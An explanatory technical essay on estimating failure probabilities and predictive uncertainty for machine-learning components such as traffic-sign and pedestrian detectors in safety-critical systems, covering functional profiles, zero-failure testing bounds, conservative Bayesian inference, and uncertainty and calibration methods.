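# Uncertainty quantification, robustness testing and interpretability as ways to characterise AI in safety-critical use

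## What it means to characterise the function of an AI component

Uncertainty quantification, robustness testing and interpretability analysis are three families of methods for finding out how a machine-learning model behaves and how far people can rely on it. They matter most where the model is part of a machine that can hurt people, such as a car, an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. A machine-learning model has no written specification like the one that programmers follow when they write a conventional program and that engineers can later check the program against. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs on a set of examples are mostly right. Those examples are the closest thing the model has to a specification, so engineers need other ways to find out what it will do with an input unlike them.

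In an automated car with a traffic-sign detector, the detector is the component, meaning the trained model under study, and the car is the system that contains it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of such a system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. A camera captures the road ahead. The detector turns the image into information that the rest of the car can use, for instance that a 50 km/h sign stands thirty metres away. Planning software computes a speed, and low-level controllers work the throttle and brakes. As the car moves, the camera captures a new scene and the loop repeats.

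An engineer who installs a road sign detector in a car needs to know how likely it is to read a sign correctly in each of the conditions the car will meet, and whether anything will alert the planning software when a reading is wrong. Accuracy on a set of test photographs provides only a small part of this information.

Even a full answer would not settle whether the car is safe, because safety is a property of the whole system. Missing a speed-limit sign does little harm if the car's map also holds the limit, but missing a stop sign can kill someone. Engineers therefore derive what each component must achieve from the hazards of the system. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper on automated driving, point out that this step is still weak because researchers have yet to connect the usual performance metrics for models with vehicle safety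 metrics. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, assumes that someone has already done the system-level analysis.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines a safety-critical system as an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. It defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and a safe system as one whose risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use.

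The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is specified to operate. ISO (2023), the international standards body, includes both static and dynamic attributes in the ODD of an automated driving system. A UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the draft regulation required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users that the vehicle can expect. European aviation guidance separates the operational domain of the overall system from the ODD of the machine-learning part inside it, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems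 in Aviation* (2026) develops this into a method for documenting both. The separation is useful because an aircraft may fly at night while one of its vision components works only by day.

### Operability and functionality

*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026), a paper for the PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, distinguishes two ways of judging such a component. One of them, operability, is a deterministic pass-or-fail check. The engineer specifies the output each input must produce, then verifies that the system produces it. In Valiaveedu's example, the system must switch on the ventilation when a thermistor reads above 70.

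Functionality is the probability that a system will complete its function across normal operation, off-normal conditions and failure scenarios. Valiaveedu argues that software assurance has relied almost entirely on operability. This approach suited static, rule-based programs but is much less suitable for neural networks.

A neural network with fixed parameters is normally deterministic too. The same image gives the same output every time, so the probability comes from the images. Unlike the operability table for the ventilation, which needs a couple of rows, a table for the sign detector would need a row for every picture a camera could take. The engineer therefore groups the pictures into conditions, such as stop signs at night in rain, and asks what share of each group the detector gets right. That probability, stated for each operating condition, is the component's functional profile.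 Valiaveedu uses "functional profile" more broadly, to mean a system's tasks together with its metrics and acceptance criteria, though the paper's template for collecting failure probabilities has one row for each range of the input.

Characterising a component's function also requires deciding what counts as failure. For detection, Valiaveedu lists three ways to fail: the system misses the hazard, misclassifies it, or recognises it correctly but sends no signal. Misclassifying a hazard can be worse than missing it. For example, a ship whose software mistakes an iceberg for floating debris may speed up when it should turn away.

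A functional profile needs a companion, the operational profile, which in reliability engineering states how often each condition occurs in use. (Valiaveedu gives this term another meaning as well, namely the conditions, inputs and performance expectations that describe normal and abnormal operation.) If w(c) is the share of use that falls in condition c, and p(c) is the probability that the component performs its function there, then the overall probability of success is the weighted sum

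P(success) = Σ w(c) × p(c).

Invented figures for the sign detector show how much this sum can hide.

| Condition | Share of use, w(c) | Probability of a correct reading, p(c) | Contribution to overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.9000 | 0.999 | 0.00090 |
| Night or rain | 0.0999 | 0.995 | 0.00050 |
| Sign half covered by snow, low sun | 0.0001 | 0.600 | 0.00004 |
| All conditions | 1.0000 | 0.9986 | 0.00144 |

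If the detector failed on every snow-covered sign, the overall figure would fall from 99.86 to 99.85 percent, and a random sample of 10,000 signs would contain about one case that could reveal the problem. Yet failing to detect a snow-covered stop sign may lead to a fatal crash. Training also gives rare conditions little weight, because the algorithm usually minimises total error over its examples, and a rare condition adds little to that total. The National Academies found that current components rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and that these components cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

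Nuclear engineers use Valiaveedu's terms, "operability" and "functionality", in a different sense. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies "operability" only to equipment covered by a plant's technical specifications, the binding operating limits in its licence, and to whatever supports that equipment. "Functionality" is the capability of other equipment to do what the plant's licensing basis requires. The NRC's current inspection procedure, *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), keeps this distinction. Which term applies depends on the equipment's legal status, and neither term refers to a probability.

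Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), the manual chapter for inspectors, equipment is either operable or inoperable, which resembles Valiaveedu's deterministic check. The NRC does not accept the probability of an accident as a reason to call equipment operable, because operability is defined as whether the equipment would work once the accident has happened. A functional profile likewise gives the chance of success once a condition has arisen, however rare that condition may be. The yes-or-no verdict still involves a judgement of likelihood, since the NRC asks for "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty, and equipment can stay operable after its chance of failure has risen somewhat.

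The NRC term closest to Valiaveedu's "functionality" is "availability" as used in probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates accident frequencies from the failure probabilities of parts. The NRC distinguishes availability from operability, so equipment can be available in the risk model but inoperable under the licence. The industry uses such terms loosely, and according to NRC training slides, people often say "operability" where "functionality" is correct. Anyone who uses Valiaveedu's distinction in a licensing document will have to define the terms there.

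Valiaveedu concedes that the functional profile of an AI component is hard to establish in edge cases and in new situations poorly represented in the training data. In one sentence, Valiaveedu proposes addressing this with uncertainty quantification, robustness testing and interpretability analysis. The paper does not test any of the three, and its template for failure probabilities contains no data. It also treats AI as a source of dependent failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards. The paper leaves open whether the three methods can supply the missing probabilities in the conditions where engineers most need them.

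### Four kinds of unusual condition

"Unusual" can mean several things, and a method that handles one may be useless for another. Hodge and colleagues sort the possibilities with a diagram of nested regions. The largest region, W, contains everything the system could encounter in the world. Inside it is C, the ODD. The model, M, approximates C but does not adequately cover part of it. M also has holes, labelled B, where the model's structure or training produces errors.

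Their example is also a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign in front of a car developed for Europe lies in W but outside C, so it is outside the ODD. A European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M, because the ODD includes it but the data cover it thinly. The model may fail to learn a third sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the highest overall score. That sign falls into B. B regions are hard to find because such a sign may look ordinary both to a driver and to the person who assembled the data.

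The diagram does not show how often conditions occur, so it cannot distinguish a rare condition inside the ODD from a common one. Most nuclear reactor operators will never see a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the core begins to lose its cooling water, but the plant's design must allow for one. Developers can still get plenty of data on such accidents by simulating them, although they then have to show that the simulation resembles a real accident. A common condition can also be missing from the data, as night driving is when a vision model's developers collect all their images by day.

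The diagram also has no separate place for conditions that someone causes on purpose. The National Academies reproduce an image of a school bus that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, recognises correctly. A perturbation too small for a person to notice makes the same network classify the bus as an ostrich. Attackers can also alter the physical scene in front of the camera. An operational profile helps little here, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the component fails, however rarely they would occur by chance.

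More training data can repair thin coverage, but it does little for a car that meets a sign from a country its makers never considered. The car has to detect that it has left its ODD and fall back on something safer. Engineers can draw the boundary of C from documents but not the boundary of M, which makes this harder. The National Academies observe that images from cameras and lidar have so many dimensions that every input is far from every other, which leaves "coverage" without a clear definition. Many projects also train on data collected for another purpose.

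Nolte and colleagues caution against blaming AI for every difficulty in automated driving. Developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, even for a car that runs entirely on hand-written rules. Choosing C in the diagram, and coping with whatever lies outside it, is therefore difficult for any automated vehicle. The gaps between C and M, and the holes in M, are specific to components that learn from data.

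Conditions also change after development ends. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Let x be an input and y its correct label. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three types of shift.

- In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation of labels to inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. A detector from a daytime data set goes to work at night: the images are darker, and a stop sign is still a stop sign.
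- In a label shift, p(y) changes while the appearance of each label, p(x|y), stays the same. Their illustration is a class that did not exist before, as when a road authority introduces a new sign.
- In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes, because new knowledge has moved the definition of a label. The authority might give an old sign a new meaning.

The causes are often mundane. A camera mounting wears and vibrates, a lens blurs, one software module works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit, or an owner imports an American car into Britain. Only the import clearly takes the vehicle out of its ODD. In the other cases, the weather, road and traffic can all stay within their specified limits while the model receives inputs that its test data never contained, so checking the ODD alone would not detect the problem.

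### How far current components fall short

The best computer-vision algorithm the National Academies cite classifies 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They give 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, as a common baseline error rate for safety-critical systems. In their first chapter, they use a 5 percent error rate for image classifiers and conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap between the two rates.

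The conclusion is probably right, but the two numbers do not measure the same thing. The 97.0 percent is the share of photographs that a 2019 model classified correctly, though the National Academies do not state whether its first answer had to be correct or only one of its first five. They give no unit for the 10⁻⁹, but they connect it with IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, and such standards usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation.

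Converting an error rate per image into a failure rate per hour takes information that neither number contains. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour, so an error rate of 3 percent would mean 3,240 wrong classifications an hour. If each of them were dangerous, the detector would need an error rate below about 10⁻¹⁴ per image to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the gap would be far wider than the quoted one. In practice most wrong classifications are harmless, because the camera records the same sign in many successive frames and one bad frame among fifty good ones usually has no effect. But errors in successive frames are not independent, because snow that hides a sign in one frame also hides it in the next. The size of the gap depends on how errors cluster and which of them affect the system, and an accuracy figure for photographs does not measure either.

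The National Academies do not expect any component to reach 10⁻⁹ by itself. They want engineers to design systems that stay safe even when the component errs, for example by adding radar and lidar for when the camera fails. This requires more of the component than good average accuracy, and they call for research on four qualities.

- Uncertainty quantification: the component states its uncertainty for each individual input, such that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy and high uncertainty triggers a safeguard.
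- Traceability and explanation: engineers can trace an error back to the training data responsible, or to a departure from the operational domain.
- Competence modelling: the component detects that an input lies outside what it has learned, as when an X-ray shows a disease that was absent from its training data.
- Robustness: the component stays accurate under a known range of disturbances to its input.

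These standards are demanding, and the National Academies present them as research goals rather than descriptions of existing products. They are a fair basis for judging the methods. The first standard requires "guarantees", which many methods cannot provide even when they give a useful indication. The fourth is limited by its own definition, because a component that withstands a known range of disturbances may still fail under one that nobody thought to include.

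Together, the three families of methods cover the four qualities, with competence modelling usually counted as part of uncertainty quantification. Uncertainty quantification adds a probability, a range or a set of alternatives to an output to show how far the output could be wrong. A car can use this to slow down when its detector's reading of a sign is doubtful.

Robustness testing changes the input in controlled ways, or searches for changes that make the component fail, and records whether the output stays correct. For some components and some kinds of change, engineers can instead prove mathematically that the output stays correct for every input in a defined set.

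Interpretability analysis examines why a model produced an output, either by scoring how much each part of the input contributed or by studying the model's internal computations. For example, it can show that a road-sign detector responds to the poles and roadside vegetation that appeared with signs in the training images, and hardly at all to the signs.

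## Estimating failure probability for each operating condition

The most direct way to obtain a functional profile is to test the component in each condition and count its failures, which requires none of the three families of methods. Valiaveedu's template for collecting failure probabilities is laid out for such a count. Each row is a range of temperature readings (70–72, 72–75, and 75 or more), and the columns hold the number of operating cycles, the two parameters of a beta distribution, and an error factor, which nuclear risk analysts use to express how uncertain a failure probability is.

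A beta distribution describes what someone knows about an unknown probability. Let q be the probability that the component fails on a single demand in some condition. The distribution gives each value of q between 0 and 1 a plausibility, and its two parameters, a and b, work like running counts of failures and successes. If the component then fails k times in n tests, a grows by k, b grows by n − k, and the average of the new distribution is

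estimated q = (a + k) / (a + b + n).

An engineer with no earlier evidence can start with a = b = 1, the uniform prior, under which every value of q is equally plausible. The estimate is then (k + 1) / (n + 2). The following figures are invented.

| Condition | Share of demands | Failures in tests | Estimated q | Contribution to overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.99 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.000396 |
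| Rare | 0.01 | 0 in 40 | 0.0238 | 0.000238 |
| Both | 1.00 | | | 0.000634 |

The component passed all 40 tests in the rare condition, yet that condition accounts for 38 percent of the estimated failure probability because 40 successes are weak evidence. A component that fails once in 50 demands would pass 40 tests in a row nearly half the time. An engineer who pooled all 10,040 tests would estimate an overall failure probability of 0.0004 and see no sign of a problem.

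The estimate for the rare condition also depends heavily on the prior. With a = b = 0.5, another common default, it falls from 0.024 to 0.012, whereas the estimate for the common condition falls only from 0.00040 to 0.00035. A risk model should therefore include the whole posterior distribution for the rare condition, not just the 0.024. Under the uniform prior, the 95 percent upper limit of that distribution is about 0.07.

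### What a run without failures proves

An engineer can avoid choosing a prior by asking how many failure-free tests would rule out a given failure probability α. If the component fails with probability α or more on each demand, and the demands are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. Suppose the engineer accepts a risk δ of being fooled by a lucky run. Then (1 − α)ⁿ must be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − α) is negative, gives

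n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For δ = 0.05, ln δ is about −3, and for small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, so n has to be at least about 3/α. If n tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 40 tests in the example show only that q is below about 7.5 percent.

Showing that q is below 0.001 takes 2,995 failure-free tests. If the condition makes up 1 percent of use, collecting that many tests from ordinary use takes about 300,000 demands. For the snow-covered signs in the earlier example, which are one sign in 10,000, it takes about 30 million signs. Developers therefore seek out rare conditions, stage or simulate them, or use importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards.

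Such numbers of tests are manageable for equipment that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites British nuclear guidelines that barred analysts from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. It takes about 30,000 failure-free tests to support that figure.

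Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, because the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works through a stricter case, in which a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure.

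Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian inference. If an observer starts with no prior knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing.

Butler and Finelli showed that testing faster than real time helps only systems that receive inputs rarely. To meet their requirement, a flight controller that reads 10 inputs a second can fail on at most about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. A neural network can process recorded images much faster than a camera takes them, but someone still has to collect enough different scenes and establish the right answer for each.

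An engineer cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of redundant components, because the components may not fail independently. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million executions, and they fail independently, a majority vote among them fails about 3 times in 10¹² executions. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to inputs that are hard for every version. The radar and lidar that the National Academies want alongside the camera may also fail together, because heavy snow can degrade more than one sensor at once. The extra sensors may well make the car safer, but estimating their combined failure probability requires measuring how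 often they fail together, which brings back the original testing problem.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, its most demanding safety level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What evidence from before the tests can add

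Engineers usually know something about a system's failure probability before they test it. They may have verified part of the design, run simulations or built similar systems. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to express this knowledge as a complete prior distribution, and choosing one for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that nobody has justified. When the tests produce no failures, the estimate can depend largely on those assumptions.

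Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial prior. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assessors state their confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and the lowest failure probability they consider credible. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements, and CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim under assessment.

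Suppose the claim is that q is at most α, with α larger than ε. After n failure-free tests, the worst distribution has two spikes. One, with probability θ, sits exactly at ε, where the component only just meets its goal. The other sits just above α, where a component that violates the claim is hardest to expose. The confidence in the claim is then at least

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − α)ⁿ].

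For the rare condition in the earlier example, an engineer might be 90 percent confident that q is at most 0.001 and want to claim that it is at most 0.01. The 40 failure-free tests raise confidence in this claim from 90 to 93 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 83 tests, compared with 299 under the zero-failure bound.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to fatal accidents, using a rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars are at least as safe, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor begins 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor begins only 10 percent confident. The comparison is loose because "confidence" means different things in the two approaches.

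The saving depends on being able to justify the initial 90 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by conventional means. This could support a claim about the car, but it provides no similar starting confidence in the sign detector. CBI also cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however many failure-free miles the cars drive. After one fatality, supporting a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles under CBI with θ = 0.9, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

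### CUBICS: counting misses by weather and light

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, counted a real detector's passes and failures in each condition. They trained YOLOv12-Large, an object-detection network, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day. Each person in an image is one trial, and the detector passes if it finds that person.

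CUBICS expresses its results in subjective logic, a notation that splits an estimate into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With the settings used here, the uncertainty is 2 / (n + 2), and the estimated success rate follows the uniform-prior rule above, with successes in place of failures. The results for people include these:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
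|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds. Pooled recall is almost identical to recall in clear daylight and does not show how low recall is in fog. Herd and colleagues put the fog result among the cases where recall looks adequate but remains uncertain, and they recommend more testing or restricted use. Their counts support a harsher judgement, because the corresponding beta distribution has a 95 percent interval from about 0.10 to 0.44, and even the upper limit is far below the clear-day figure. The interval is valid only if the 22 people are independent trials.

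In the most extreme case, the validation images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple proportion would give a recall of zero, but CUBICS gives 0.33, with an uncertainty of 0.67. The high uncertainty is a useful warning, but the 0.33 comes entirely from the prior, so an engineer who used it alone would be crediting the detector with a detection it never made.

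Herd and colleagues also simulated eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true rates but remained uncertain for the rare situations. This confirms the arithmetic when each situation has a constant failure probability, as in the simulation, but on a road that probability may vary.

These recall figures give equal weight to a distant, half-hidden pedestrian and one directly in front of the car, though missing the second is far more dangerous. They are therefore not yet the probability that the detector performs its safety function. An engineer would have to decide which misses matter before putting the figures into a functional profile.

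### Choosing the conditions

Valiaveedu's temperature ranges are easy to define because the input is a single number. For images, someone has to decide which features of the scene define a condition. Broad conditions can hide failures. For example, a detector might mostly miss people in dark clothing at night, when the only category is "night". If such people are more common in use than in the tests, the estimated failure probability for night will be too low.

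The more narrowly operating conditions are defined, the less data there is for each one. Ten features with four possible values each produce more than a million combinations, and showing a failure probability below 0.001 in every one would take about 3 billion failure-free tests. Herd and colleagues propose hierarchical models, which use evidence from one condition to estimate failure probability in related ones. This reduces the number of tests needed, but it assumes that performance in one condition is informative about performance in another. The overall estimate also leaves out any condition that nobody thought to define.

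Wrongly labelled conditions also distort the estimates. Herd and colleagues found that moving even small amounts of clear-day data into the fog category visibly raised the estimated failure probability for fog, because there was so little real fog data to dilute them.

### Dependent trials and incomplete logs

All the formulas so far assume that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows or overrides a car's planned movement. They count each decision as a trial, rather than each camera frame, and still call independence "only approximate, at best". The assumption may be even less accurate for the 22 people in fog, since several can appear in one photograph and the same patch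 of fog can hide them all.

Under a standard correction from survey statistics, n trials in groups of m, with correlation ρ between outcomes in the same group, carry about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent trials. For example, 10,000 images from 100 drives, with 100 images per drive and a correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to about 917 independent images. The rule of three then gives a limit of roughly 0.3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. If a rare condition appears in only two or three drives, more frames from those drives add very little information, and the engineer needs new drives.

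CBI can account for some of this doubt. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) treat two probabilities as unknown: the failure probability and the probability that the next run fails when the last one did. The assessor states a prior confidence that the runs are dependent and again seeks a conservative answer.

A monitor can fail by overriding a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative. Some outcomes are also hard to classify. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, analysts can't tell from that alone whether braking was necessary, so they have to simulate what the car would have done without the intervention.

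### Moving the estimate to another site

Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same software is more reliable at one site than at another. With a functional profile, an engineer can partly account for this by keeping the failure probability for each condition and changing only the weights. In the invented example, if the rare condition made up 10 percent of demands instead of 1 percent, the overall failure estimate would rise from 0.00063 to 0.0027. This works only if the conditions capture every relevant difference between the sites.

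A model can perform much worse in a new setting than its developer reported. The health-records company Epic supplied American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, a measure on which guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays.

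Different patients are only part of the explanation, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined the onset of sepsis differently. The news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of onset and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Local training may make the model fit each hospital better, but each hospital then has a different component that needs its own test results.

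When the component stays the same, CBI can apply some evidence from one operating condition to another. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city and is moving to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles to support the claim of human-level safety. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million more, and at 80 percent about 170 million. The last figure is so large because driving in the first city cannot resolve the assessor's doubt about whether the second is more dangerous.

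*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The exact figures need checking, because the paper reports a confidence of 0.844 for 200 summer scenarios and no winter evidence, whereas the CBI formula above gives 0.827 for the same inputs (θ = 0.8, ε = 10⁻⁴, α = 10⁻³).

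In both examples, the assessor applies evidence to a setting they believe is no harder. Engineers who worry about unusual conditions usually need to apply evidence from an easier setting to a harder one, such as from clear roads to fog or from a clean lens to a dirty one. An assessor who expects fog to be harder cannot make the assumption that the transfer depends on, so the component gets no credit in fog for a long record in clear weather.

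## Predictive uncertainty and calibration

Counting failures gives a single probability of failure for a whole condition. The detector that Herd and colleagues tested missed 42 percent of the people on rainy nights, but that figure does not show which images the detector is likely to get wrong. An uncertainty value for each output could help identify them. It might also help in conditions with few tests, as long as the value rises for inputs unlike the training data.

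Researchers divide predictive uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. When snow covers most of a speed-limit sign, the visible pixels may fit a 30 and an 80 equally well. More training images of snow-covered signs will not resolve this ambiguity, so the system needs another sensor or a fallback. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as a sign that appears in only a few training images. More data can reduce this kind, so an engineer can collect more images of the rare sign.

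*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), stresses that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. For example, the speed limit on a snow-covered sign is unknowable from one camera image, but a map or a second camera might reveal it.

### How a network produces an uncertainty value

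The cheapest value is softmax confidence. The last layer of a classifier computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the K scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The softmax function converts a classifier's scores into probabilities, the largest of which is the confidence. If a road-sign classifier's scores for "stop", "give way" and "no entry" are 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Softmax divides all the probability among the classes in the training data, so a sign that belongs to none of them still gets a confidence value. In the many networks built from piecewise-linear units called ReLUs, the gaps between scores usually keep growing as the input moves further from the training data, which drives the confidence towards 1.

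Bayesian neural networks replace the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over possible weights. Let w be the weights and D the training data. The prediction for an input x is an average over all settings of the weights:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

The posterior p(w|D) is large for weights that fit the training data and agree with the developer's prior assumptions. All plausible weights give nearly the same output for inputs where the data tightly constrain the answer, but their outputs can diverge for other inputs. This divergence measures epistemic uncertainty.

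Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so developers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, typically a separate Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior itself, which is more accurate but takes a great deal of computation. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and fits a Gaussian around its weights, using the curvature of the training loss. Gillis and Trappenberg cite experiments with Markov chain Monte Carlo which confirmed that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from the real posterior.

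Monte Carlo dropout estimates a network's uncertainty using dropout, a common training technique. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which reduces the network's reliance on any one of them. Developers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on and run the same image through the network 30 times, they get 30 slightly different outputs. The average is the prediction, and the spread indicates the uncertainty. The method needs only one training run, but each image takes 30 computations, and the spread depends partly on how many units the developer chose to switch off.

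A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data. According to *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), the members differ only in their random starting weights and in the randomness of training. Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates, but every member needs its own training run. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser avoids the extra runs by comparing the predictions of intermediate versions saved during a single run.

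Evidential methods need only one network and one computation. For each class, the network outputs a non-negative number called evidence. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With two classes and total evidence n, a common measure of the uncertainty is 2 / (n + 2), the same formula as in CUBICS. In CUBICS, n is the number of people who appeared in the test images, whereas in an evidential network it is a learned function of the image and does not count observations.

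*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) notes that most methods in which the network directly outputs its uncertainty are aimed at the aleatoric kind, whereas dropout and ensembles typically approximate the epistemic kind. Developers often combine the two types of method.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For class probabilities p_k it is

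H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. Suppose an ensemble has M members and p_m is the output of member m. The entropy of their average splits into two terms:

H[(1/M) Σ p_m] = (1/M) Σ H[p_m] + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual members is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much the members disagree and is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

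Three cases with two members show how the split behaves. The second column gives each member's probability for "stop sign".

| Case | Members' outputs | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members contradict each other | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 bit | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Both undecided | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both confident and wrong | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 bit | 0.29 | 0.00 |

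*Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) explains that an ensemble's total entropy can be high because its members disagree or because each member gives a flat distribution, and that splitting the total into these two sources distinguishes the cases. A car could brake in both cases, but only disagreement suggests to the developers that more training data would help.

When both members are confident and wrong, every measure is low. The values are the same as when both are confident and right, because the formula does not include the true label. This is the dangerous case in an unusual condition, because nothing triggers the fallback. It can easily arise because ensemble members share their training data and therefore its gaps. If roadside poles predicted stop signs in the training images, all the members may have learned to respond to poles. The programs in Knight and Leveson's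 experiment failed together for a similar reason, even though different people wrote them.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A component is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the signs that it reads with a confidence of 0.9, it should read 90 percent correctly. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, then compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

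ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average.

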